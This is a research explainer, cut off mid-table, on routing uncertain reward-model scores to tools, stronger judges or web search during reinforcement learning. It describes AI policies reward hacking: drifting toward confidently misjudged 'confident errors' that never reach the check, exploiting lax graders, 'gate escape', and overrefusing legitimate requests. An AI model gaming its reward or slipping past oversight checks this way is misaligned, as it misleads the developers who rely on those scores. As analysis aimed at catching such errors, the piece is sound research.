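# Escalating from cheap reward models to tool verification when the reward model is uncertain

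## How a cheap reward model hands doubtful answers to a tool

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A long training run needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. The reward model is cheap to run but sometimes wrong. Many questions can be checked more reliably by searching the web, running the program in question or simulating the physics, but these checks take more time and money per answer. One compromise is to score every answer with the reward model and use the better check only when that score looks doubtful.

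The weakness of this compromise is that the tool never checks answers the reward model confidently overrates. Those answers still earn reward, so training encourages more of them.

### The policy, the reward model and the update

The model under training is the *policy*. In the basic loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates completions to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights using the scores. Here, a *cheap reward model* is a learned scorer that rates every output with little compute, from the text alone. Its developers fit it to examples of better and worse answers.

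The adjustment of the weights is a *policy-gradient update*. In its simplest form it reads:

Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, produces answer y to prompt x, and the gradient points in the direction that makes y more likely. The reward for y is r, the baseline b is typically the average reward over several answers to the same prompt, and η sets the step size. The update makes y more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below it. A common variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each prompt and also divides r − b by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

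This formula uses only the reward's value, so a guessed reward of 0.95 changes the weights by the same amount as a calculated one.

### What a tool adds

A *tool verifier* checks an output using outside evidence or computation. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this differs from a reward model that reasons only in words, using a counting problem about choosing three distinct numbers from 1 to 100. The candidate solution gives the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34 as 5,884. The text-only reward model goes over the calculation, repeats the wrong figure and passes the solution. A verifier with a Python interpreter calculates the correct figure, 5,984, and fails the solution. The text-only model's error is a *false acceptance*, the approval of a wrong output. Refusing a correct output is a *false rejection*.

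Tools reduce such mistakes but don't eliminate them. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) built a small verifier for scientific answers that decides case by case whether to call a Python interpreter or a unit converter. They trained this decision with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, a bonus of 0.5 if it also used a tool, and a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong verdict reached without one. Of the verdicts that used a tool, 76.9% were right before this stage and 90.0% after it.

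Tool verification also cannot fix a badly chosen target. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, distinguishes verifier error from specification error because a better judge fixes only the first. For example, running a program's tests shows whether it passes them, but not whether they test the right thing.

### The escalation rule

*Escalation* means sending an output from the cheap reward model to a more expensive check. The loop runs as follows.

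1. The policy produces an answer, and the cheap reward model gives it a score s.
2. A further calculation attaches an uncertainty u to that score.
3. The *escalation rule* compares u with a threshold τ.
4. If u is at or below τ, the score s becomes the reward. If u is above τ, the answer goes to the tool verifier, and the tool's verdict v becomes the reward.
5. The policy-gradient update uses whichever number came out.

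The *escalation rate* is the share of outputs sent to the tool, and it largely determines the total cost. If a reward model score costs 1 unit and a tool check costs 100, an escalation rate of 30% costs an average of 31 units per answer, compared with at least 100 for checking every answer.

Several measures can supply the uncertainty u. The *score margin* is the gap between the scores of two rival answers, or between one score and the pass mark, and a small gap indicates doubt. *Distance from training data* measures how unlike the reward model's training examples the answer is. *Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of scores that several reward models give to one output, and it misses any *shared error*, which all the models make in the same direction. *Agreement among samples* needs only one model, and measures how often it reaches the same verdict when it judges the same answer several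 times with some randomness.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) measures how well agreement among samples identifies a critic model's errors. The critic assesses ideas for improving machine-learning systems, and the check is to try the idea out. With 16 runs of the critic per idea and a threshold of 0.25, the rule sends about 30% of ideas to the check and catches about 70% of the critic's errors. These figures imply that errors are more than five times as common among the ideas sent to the check as among the rest, so agreement does help locate errors, though about 30% of them still go unchecked.

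Those are *confident errors*, outputs that the reward model scores wrongly while reporting low uncertainty, so they do not go to the tool. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when they labelled the training data for their own verifier. They collected nine annotations per sample from three models and sent a sample to a stronger model if more than three of the nine differed. They kept only the 63,000 or so of 1.14 million samples that had some disagreement, so they set aside any sample on which all nine annotations made the same mistake.

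A reward model can be unsure for different reasons. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity, where a model cannot recover the right answer in some region (because the labels there conflict, for instance), from novelty, where an example is too unlike the training data. A related distinction is between *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little training data and shrinks with more, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from disagreement or noise in the labels and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. A small score margin mostly reflects ambiguity, while a distance measure detects novelty. A tool can help in either case if the question has a factual answer, but a web search will not settle a disagreement between graders whose tastes differ.

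The threshold makes sense only if u is meaningful. The usual standard is *calibration*, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 95% of the answers that a calibrated model scores at 0.95 are correct.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers worked on classifiers that can decline to answer long before language models existed. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow in 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow gave an optimal rule for declining and a general relation between the error rate and the refusal rate.

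Suppose a classifier incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label, and c for refusing to answer, where c is less than one half. If the most likely label has probability p, guessing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should refuse when 1 − p is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) writes this condition as p ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the classifier keeps any label whose probability exceeds 0.8. The escalation rule is the same, with a tool call in place of a refusal and c as the loss assigned to the call.

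Chow's rule needs the true p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later study that tested its methods on remote-sensing images, shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates of p contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, Chow's rule accepts a wrong label with an estimated p of 0.95, which is an early form of the confident error.

The use of several models has a different precursor, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). *Query by Committee* considers a learner that can ask a teacher for labels, where asking is the step that takes the most effort. The learner trains a committee of models on the same data and asks the teacher only about inputs that split the committee in half. In the paper's simplest case, a guessing game, the teacher answers "higher" or "lower". With random questions, the error falls roughly as one over the number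 of questions. If each question halves the remaining interval, it also halves the error, and a large enough committee comes close to this rate. The analysis assumes that some possible member of the committee matches the teacher exactly and that candidate inputs come from a fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the first assumption, and it doesn't guarantee the second because the policy generates the inputs and changes after every update.

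Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to the oversight of AI systems. It says that a key property of a cheap AI judge is the ability to seek further guidance, so the judge "must know what it doesn't know" and should be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. The paper also proposes matching effort to the stakes, which a threshold based only on uncertainty ignores, so that low-consequence actions pass with little checking. It notes that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably, and that a policy may behave adversarially because a judge is scoring it, whereas most machine-learning methods assume an environment that doesn't change.

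### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the policy has two strategies, honest attempts and confident errors. The reward model is always uncertain about honest attempts, so they all go to the tool, which is never wrong and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since 60% of honest attempts are right, their average reward is 0.60. Confident errors always give a wrong answer, but the reward model scores them at 0.95 with little uncertainty, so they never reach the tool. They start as 1% of outputs. Each update multiplies a strategy's weight by e raised to the power of its average reward, and its new share of outputs is its weight divided by the total weight.

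The odds of a confident error start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of e^0.35, about 1.42, with every update. They become even after ln 99 / 0.35 updates, or about 13.

| Updates | Confident errors | Mean reward | Escalation rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 99% | 59% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.62 | 95% | 57% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.69 | 75% | 45% |
| about 13 | 50% | 0.78 | 50% | 30% |
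| 20 | 92% | 0.92 | 8% | 5% |

The reward climbs from 0.60 to 0.78 in the first 13 updates of this run, and tool use falls by half. Both changes look like improvements, but accuracy also falls by half. This is *overoptimisation*, in which training keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls.

An audit at the start would have given little warning, because only 2.5% of wrong answers go unchecked by the tool at that point. By the thirteenth update about 71% do, although neither the reward model nor the threshold has changed. Good calibration would not have helped much either. Suppose that exactly 95% of the answers scoring 0.95 in the reward model's test data were right. The other 5% are confident errors, and training can concentrate the policy's output on errors like these.

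Multiplying weights is a cartoon of a policy-gradient step, but a closer analysis can produce the same drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation for the share p of bad outputs under GRPO:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p² (1 − p)²

J is the rate at which the verifier credits good outputs minus the rate at which it credits bad ones, and σ(p) is the spread of the rewards. Bad outputs dwindle if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. Treating honest attempts as the good outputs and confident errors as the bad ones gives J = 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35.

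That substitution matters. If the outputs were sorted by correctness instead, J would stay positive throughout, because right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn at most 0.95. The equation would then predict rising accuracy. The example goes wrong because the policy cannot produce right answers at will. It can attempt the problem, which is rewarded 60% of the time, or produce a confident error, which is rewarded every time.

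### What the example takes for granted

Some of the reward model's errors are bound to be confident ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the set of accepted errors for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker marks answers right or wrong. For a prompt x, the set contains all answers y with R(x, y) = 1 and c(x, y) = 0, where R is the verifier's verdict and c is the truth. If the verifier is fixed, the set stays the same during training, and only the policy's probability of producing an answer in it changes. Escalation shrinks the set to the accepted errors for which the reward model's uncertainty is below the threshold.

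There is decent evidence that policies find errors that their grader accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy trained against a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, with one trained against a costlier grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The first policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the second's was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Even with the costlier grader, a stronger reference panel rejected 15–21% of the newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science. The panel can also be wrong, though. The graders ran without an uncertainty filter, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors would have looked doubtful enough to escalate.

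The policy also has to be able to reach the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that this does not always happen, using experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell inside a certain interval. Most of these runs only learned more slowly, and the false-acceptance rate stayed below 0.3. In some settings, mostly with wider intervals, the rate rose to around 0.5 and progress levelled off. Intervals near a length of 300 did the most damage, probably because answers also settle at about that length under a correct verifier.

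In the invented example, a lower starting share only delays the spread of errors. If they started at one in a million outputs, they would reach half of all outputs after about 39 updates. The problem is less severe in real training because each update uses only answers that the policy samples, so a rare enough error may never be rewarded.

Confident errors become more common only if their average reward is higher than that of honest attempts. If the two are equal, the share of confident errors stays the same. If honest attempts were right 97% of the time, a strategy of confident errors with a reward of 0.95 would slowly disappear. If they were right 20% of the time, it would reach half of all outputs in about six updates. Hard problems are therefore the most vulnerable, and a developer also has the most reason to want a tool for them. The example is too pessimistic in holding the accuracy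 of honest attempts at 60%. The tool gives these attempts correct feedback, so training should improve them too, and the outcome depends on whether they improve faster than confident errors spread. *Verify Less, Evolve More* includes a test that used only the critic's predictions as the reward. On two selected tasks, the policy generally kept improving over as many as 160 training steps, so a grader with known errors need not ruin a run of that length.

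Finally, this calculation holds only if nothing else checks the confident errors. A second threshold for suspiciously good scores would change it, as would a *random check*, which sends some outputs to the tool by chance even when the reward model is confident. A quota would also change it. If the most uncertain 60% of answers always go to the tool, only 40% skip it, so the tool must start catching confident errors once they exceed 40% of outputs.

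### Whether drift triggers its own checks

The example keeps the uncertainty of confident errors low throughout, but a defender of escalation can reasonably reply that training could raise it. As training changes the policy, its outputs move away from the examples used to train the reward model. Hendrickx and colleagues list drift among the causes of novel inputs, which distance-based signals are designed to detect. As the policy moves towards the errors, u could therefore rise enough to send them to the tool. Developers could also train the reward model on such cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) suggests passing the most uncertain samples to human annotators, whose labels could cover responses missing from the original preference data.

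The trigger would not have to catch every confident error. If a share d of these errors starts to trigger the tool, their average reward drops to 0.95 · (1 − d), which falls below 0.60 once d passes 37%.

An error that triggers a check gets a reward of 0, so the updates make it rarer, while an error that doesn't trigger one keeps its reward of 0.95. If the policy can reach any errors of the second kind, those are the ones that survive, whatever u measures. The experiment with answer lengths suggests that such errors can be within reach, since the easiest fault to exploit lay close to the policy's normal output, where a distance measure is least likely to react. Google DeepMind's paper similarly reports that the standard algorithms for active learning, the family of methods that includes query by committee, often fail when the task is to find adversarial failures.

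## A preference model that calls a stronger judge during training

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, by Zhenghao Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon, trains a policy with a loop much like the one above, but scores responses in pairs. The stronger judge is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. R1 isn't a tool, because it runs no code and looks nothing up. It reads the same two responses as the reward model, so a well-written falsehood can mislead both.

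*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used one model, Gemma-3-12B, as both policy and judge on grade-school maths problems. In three of five runs, the judge passed more answers as training went on, while the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. A second judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted over 60% of wrong answers when it judged them directly, but 1% or less of the same answers when it had to commit to its own solution first. Solving the problem independently is a step towards what a tool does, whereas R1, in Xu's system, starts from the responses.

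Replacing R1 with a tool would also change what the check covers. R1's instructions list six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. A search or a code run can often show whether a response is correct, but it helps little with the other five criteria, so a developer would need a rule for combining the tool's result with the preference model's. Tools also usually check one response at a time, whereas this system compares two.

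### Why the cheap model scores pairs

Developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 103 and 101. Both predict that 88% of people prefer the first answer, so comparison data can't show which model is better. Yet their scores for the first answer differ by 100, which would count as a large disagreement in an ensemble. A single response's score therefore has no well-defined uncertainty under this model. Human ratings of individual responses would fix the scale, but Xu and colleagues note that good ratings are scarcer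 than comparisons.

The objection applies only to raw scores. The difference between two scores is well defined, so one could measure how much an ensemble of ordinary reward models disagrees about that difference. Xu and colleagues use a more direct method. They train a pairwise *preference model*, which reads the prompt with both responses and estimates the difference in reward. Training it is a classification problem, predicting which response the annotators preferred, so standard methods for measuring uncertainty apply.

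### How SNGP measures unfamiliarity

The preference model uses SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process), which attaches an approximate Gaussian process to the end of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its training data.

The network, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, turns each pair into a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch its inputs, which helps keep distances between these vectors meaningful. A final layer passes h through 4,096 cosine functions with fixed random weights to produce a list of features φ. The raw difference g is a learned weighted sum of these features.

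After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix C that records which kinds of pair the model has met:

C⁻¹ = 0.001 · I + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ φᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the training pairs, and the weight wᵢ is largest for pairs that the model considers close calls. For a new pair with features φ, the uncertainty and the final difference are

u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀCφ) and p = g / u.

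Each training pair shrinks C in the direction of its own features. If a new pair resembles many training pairs, φᵀCφ is close to zero and u is close to 1. An unfamiliar pair has a higher u. Dividing by u also pulls the estimated difference towards zero for unfamiliar pairs, so the system slightly penalises uncertain rewards even when it does not escalate them.

Xu and colleagues call R1 when u, which tracks epistemic uncertainty, is high, rather than when g is small, because R1 may make up for missing data but cannot settle a difference of taste. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports this choice in a different setting, where a judge picks the best of several answers and can consult a better scorer on a quarter of the prompts. Consulting it where the judge's scores were closest captured only 5% of the possible gain, while consulting it where the judge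 gave the widest confidence intervals captured 26%.

However, u measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether its score is wrong. The same network computes the score and h. If the network doesn't encode the detail that makes an answer wrong, the answer's h will be close to those of right answers, and it will get a similarly high score and low uncertainty.

### From verdicts to updates

The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response with the other three. The *advantage* of response i, which plays the part of r − b in the policy-gradient update, is

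Aᵢ = r(yᵢ) − ⅓ Σ r(yⱼ) = ⅓ Σ (r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ)), with both sums over the other three responses.

The second form contains only differences, so a preference model can supply all the inputs to the update. Four responses make six pairs. For each pair, the router uses the preference model's difference p if u is at or below the threshold, and otherwise calls R1. The system converts R1's verdict to a difference of 2 if the first response is better, −2 if the second is better, and 0 if they tie. A difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 88%.

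Pairwise escalation gives R1 several chances to catch a bad response. Suppose R1 judges a response worse than two of its rivals, for a score of −2 each, while the preference model confidently and wrongly puts it 3 points above the third. Its advantage is (−2 − 2 + 3) / 3, or about −0.33, so the update still makes it less likely. R1 has no say on a response only if none of its three comparisons is uncertain, but this is common at the escalation rates that Xu and colleagues used. If the router sent 9% of pairs to R1 independently, about 75% of responses would have no comparison judged by R1. At 18%, the figure would be about 55%. Uncertain pairs probably cluster on unfamiliar prompts, which would raise both figures.

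### Results against random routing

Xu and colleagues trained the preference model on 6,766 human comparisons from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. They tested the router on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks of response pairs with known winners, and used it to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy on 19,456 prompts. As a control, they used a router that made about the same number of calls to R1 but chose the pairs at random.

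| Test | Pairs sent to R1 | No routing | Random routing | Uncertainty routing | R1 on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, accuracy | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, accuracy | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate of the trained policy | about 18% | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.8 | not run |

The benchmark results are convincing. R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they are harder, but uncertainty routing still beat random routing in equal time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds with nearly twice as many calls. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar advantage of 1.5 to 5 points over random escalation with a different family of cheap judges. It also found that the savings depend heavily on the cheap model. On the LLMBar benchmark, a weak first judge had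 to escalate 80% of items to come within a point of the expensive judge, Claude Opus, while a strong one had to escalate only 10%.

The training results are much weaker evidence. Arena-Hard measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, so it tests how well the policy persuades another language model. The 95% intervals for uncertainty routing (27.6 to 31.7) and random routing (26.5 to 30.3) overlap. Random routing with 6.4% of pairs scored 26.5, lower than no routing. Either chance alone moves these scores by a point or two, or mixing R1's verdicts with the preference model's differences lowers them. Uncertainty routing still beat random routing at all three thresholds on Arena-Hard and also on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a language model as judge.

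### The pairs that R1 never judged

The router sends 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to R1 and leaves the other 55.9%, about which the preference model is confident, to the preference model. This system scores 81.9, against 88.1 when R1 judges every pair. Since R1 judges the same 44.1% in both cases, the 6.2-point gap must come from the other 55.9%, where R1 would be about 11 points more accurate than the preference model (6.2 / 0.559). If R1 is wrong on 12% of those pairs, as it is on the whole benchmark, the preference model is wrong on about 23%. The preference model's error rate there could be as low as 11% if R1 makes no mistakes on those pairs, or as high as 32% if all of R1's mistakes are on them. These estimates are rough because the accuracies are averages over four domains, while the escalation rate counts pairs.

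An error rate of 23% would mean that about 40% of the preference model's mistakes never reach R1. The same calculation for RewardBench gives a gap of only about one point, so the problem depends on the data. RM-Bench is designed to mislead reward models with style. On its hard subset, the preference model alone scored 44.9%, worse than guessing, and the router raised this only to 65.3%, against 78.9% for R1. A policy can learn to produce wrong answers that are polished in this way.

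The router escalated far less often during training. The threshold that sent 44% of RM-Bench pairs to R1 sent only 9% of the policy's pairs, and the 18% in the table required a lower threshold. A harmless explanation is that general instructions resemble the preference model's training data more than RM-Bench's maths and code do. But the rate would also be low if the policy's errors looked familiar to the preference model. The appendix lacks the data needed to test either explanation. It gives the total number of calls for each run, but not the escalation rate over time or the preference model's accuracy on the pairs it kept.

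A log of the escalation rate could have raised suspicion but not settled the question. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a record of prompts, responses and verifier verdicts looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, because nothing in the record depends on which answers are actually correct. The proof assumes a fixed verifier and no escalation, but the same reasoning applies to pairs that are never sent to R1. Estimating the error rate on those pairs requires checking some of them independently, for example a random sample.

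The run was also short. With 256 prompts per batch, one pass through the data comes to 76 updates, and a penalty for moving away from the original model restrained the policy throughout. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini did not peak until step 200. In the medical runs with that grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 points by the end. Steps differ in size between studies, so the comparison is loose, but 76 updates may be too few for a policy to find and exploit confident errors.

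Xu's router uses both a reasoning judge and a non-reasoning judge, which decides at least 80% of the pairs, so longer runs could lead to either reward hacking or continued improvement. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in policies trained on non-reasoning judges, while policies trained on reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge, most rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The stronger judge was also a language model, so some of this improvement may be better persuasion.

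### Later training runs behind a gate

*Verify Less, Evolve More* also trained a policy to propose ideas for machine-learning systems, and tested only those on which its critic's votes were too divided. With a budget of 10,000 tests, testing every proposal allowed about 40 updates, while selective testing allowed about 110. The smaller of two policies started with a benchmark score of 18.75 and reached 19.57 with full testing and 25.21 with selective testing. The larger one started at 18.67 and reached 19.29 and 24.55, respectively.

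These scores come from running the proposals, so overly generous ratings from the critic cannot have inflated them. They suggest that a gated reward can be well worth having even if some of its confident verdicts are wrong. But the comparison holds the number of trials equal, not the number of updates, so it doesn't show how much the critic's unchecked errors harmed training. The escalation rate averaged 36.3% in training, slightly above the roughly 30% on fixed data. This is evidence against a large shift towards proposals the critic rates confidently, though the rate could still have fallen late in training. The paper does not report how many of the untested proposals received the wrong reward.

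*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this directly. Its cheap reward model is Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. A verdict counts as confident if Jev gives either side a probability of at least 93%. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses in a human-labelled test set and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A threshold of 99% would have cut these misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but it would have escalated 63% of all responses.

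They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B policies for 300 steps, and two other judges that didn't affect the reward labelled the outputs. In 11 runs, the reward on harmful prompts was Jev's probability that the response was harmless, with no escalation. According to the main reference judge, confident misses, meaning harmful responses that Jev confidently passed as harmless, became less common in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. In most runs, though, they made up a larger share of the remaining harm after training, because training removed detectable harm faster than these misses.

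This result is better than the invented example in the previous section would suggest, probably because of the task. A policy can always refuse a harmful request and earn close to the full reward, so it has little to gain from a response that the reward model confidently misjudges. It can't earn that reward by refusing a hard maths problem.

When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1, the rate of harmful responses that were confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. They call this *gate escape*. Rounding gives a refusal and a slightly suspicious answer the same reward. In 92% of the response groups for harmful prompts, all eight rewards were identical, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Many tools return only pass or fail, so a tool verifier could cause the same problem.

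A further set of runs added escalation, with GPT-4o-mini judging the responses that Jev was unsure about. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became more common on Llama and less common on Qwen, but neither change was significant overall. On medical and mental-health prompts, the rise on Llama was significant in both runs. That analysis was post hoc, and the second reference judge found no significant change on those prompts, so the result is only a tentative warning. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless responses that Jev was unsure about, and the Llama policies trained with it refused more borderline but legitimate requests.

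Two human annotators labelled 200 responses from late in two of the Llama runs without escalation. Among the responses that Jev confidently passed and the main reference judge flagged, they judged only 13.3% harmful, so the automatic labels overstate the problem considerably. The annotators often disagreed, and never both labelled the same confident miss as harmful. Lee and colleagues didn't reproduce Xu's pairwise router, which needs a different kind of judge, so no one has made these measurements on that system.

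The audit produced ten confident misses whose final human label was harmful. Lee and colleagues showed them to stronger judges to see whether escalation would have helped. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each.

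## Searching the web only for doubtful claims

Unlike R1, a web search brings in outside evidence, but a long answer makes a poor search query. Fact-checking systems therefore split it into *atomic claims*, short statements that can each be true or false, and check them separately. For example, "Marie Curie came from Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic claims.

The cost of checking grows with the number of claims. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, put it at about $0.02 per claim, even with a cheap language model and searches at $0.001 each. Xu and colleagues' training run scored about 78,000 responses. If each response had contained 20 claims, checking every claim at that rate would have cost about $31,000.

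Splitting also introduces errors. Xie and colleagues examined 135 claims that their system had got wrong. Thirteen were not claims at all (one was just the name Elvis Presley), and another 20 were unclear or subjective, such as a statement about how many sons an unnamed "he" had.

### FIRE: a verdict or another search

FIRE gives a language model the claim and any evidence collected so far, and the model returns either a verdict or a search query. There is no evidence at first, so a verdict at that point relies on the model's memory. If the model returns a query, the system adds snippets from a Google search to the evidence and asks again. The loop ends when the model gives a verdict or when consecutive queries or results become nearly identical. FIRE also limits the number of searches, after which the model must give a verdict.

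The verdict from memory corresponds to the reward model's score, and the search corresponds to the tool. However, FIRE doesn't use a numerical uncertainty estimate or a threshold. The same step that produces the verdict also determines whether the model is confident enough.

Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with three systems that always search, using 559 claims from three datasets. The closest of these, SAFE, runs a fixed number of searches for each claim. The last column below covers FacTool-QA, the dataset where searching made the most difference.

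| System and model | Model cost | Search cost | Hours | False claims caught, FacTool-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 | 79% |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 | 59% |
| FIRE without written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | $0.07 | $0.59 | 0.54 | 61% |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.62 | 77% |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.31 | 71% |

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cut language model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with the average of its rivals. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE spent about 15 times less on searches with GPT-4o-mini and about 5 times less with GPT-4o. At $0.00105 per search, those costs work out to about five searches per claim for SAFE, about one per claim for FIRE with GPT-4o, and about one for every three claims for FIRE with GPT-4o-mini.

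FIRE and SAFE had similar accuracy overall. The usual measure is the F1 score, which here combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE's F1 for false claims was slightly higher than SAFE's on two datasets (0.53 against 0.51, and 0.70 against 0.64). On FacTool-QA it was lower (0.59 against 0.67) because FIRE accepted 41% of the false claims and SAFE only 21%. FacTool-QA has just 56 false claims, so FIRE accepted about 11 more than SAFE, but accepting false claims is the error that matters most for a reward.

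The table also gives a reason to be wary of self-assessed confidence. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model, yet it searched only a third as often as GPT-4o. When Xie and colleagues told it not to write out its reasoning, its searches roughly tripled. The model had the same knowledge both times, so its decision to search depends partly on how it reaches a verdict. A system that relies on that decision could therefore search more or less often after a change to the prompt.

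Xie and colleagues tested several remedies for overconfidence on a separate set of 631 claims. Requiring at least one search per claim raised the search cost from $0.44 to $0.83. The system caught 78% of false claims instead of 74%, but it accepted only 81% of true claims instead of 84%, and F1 for false claims stayed at 0.67. Requiring two searches lowered F1 to 0.64. A prompt that told the model to be less strict and avoid overconfidence didn't help either. Xie and colleagues concluded that most claims are easy and that extra searches can add noise.

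That conclusion is reasonable for a fact-checker, which checks each false claim once, but a policy can repeat any false claim that earns a reward. Still, the test suggests that confidence was not the main problem on this dataset, since forcing the system to search did not catch most of the claims it had missed. The review of 135 failures supports this. It attributes 16 to wrong facts in the model's memory, 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence, and most of the others to faulty reasoning, debatable topics or problems in the datasets.

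### Combining certainty with consistency

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) introduces PCC, a method that replaces the model's own estimate of its confidence with two calculated scores.

*Certainty* comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word when asked for a verdict:

certainty = |P(True) − P(False)|

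The one exception is that certainty is set at 1 if the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict, such as "True" and "true", even if the two verdicts are almost equally likely. For example, if the model gives those two tokens probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and gives two forms of "False" 0.24 and 0.21, the formula would give a certainty of 0.10, but the exception sets it at 1.

*Consistency* measures how compatible the model's explanations are under different assumptions about the claim. The model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several more assuming it is false. A second, smaller model estimates the probability that the two explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average probability.

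Two thresholds, α for certainty and β for consistency, divide claims into four groups.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| At least α | At least β | Answers without a search |
| At least α | Below β | Searches for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| Below α | At least β | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Below α | Below β | Runs a deep search, with repeated queries and reviews of the evidence |

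Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds from the distributions of the two scores, but don't give their values. They also don't report the error rate among claims answered without a search, which a developer would need to know before using the gate in training.

The second row is the most relevant to confident errors, because FIRE would probably accept many of these claims without searching. The system picks the two explanations that contradict each other most and prompts the model for a search query to settle the disagreement. On these claims, the targeted query beat a generic deep search on all three test datasets. Its F1, averaged over true and false claims, was 0.66 against 0.58 on SciFact (expert-written scientific claims), 0.67 against 0.55 on FELM-WK (general knowledge), and 0.57 against 0.55 on HoVER (claims that combine four linked facts).

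Across all claims, PCC usually beat FIRE. Each cell gives F1 for true claims, then for false ones.

| Dataset | FIRE, GPT-4o | PCC, GPT-4o | FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | PCC, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
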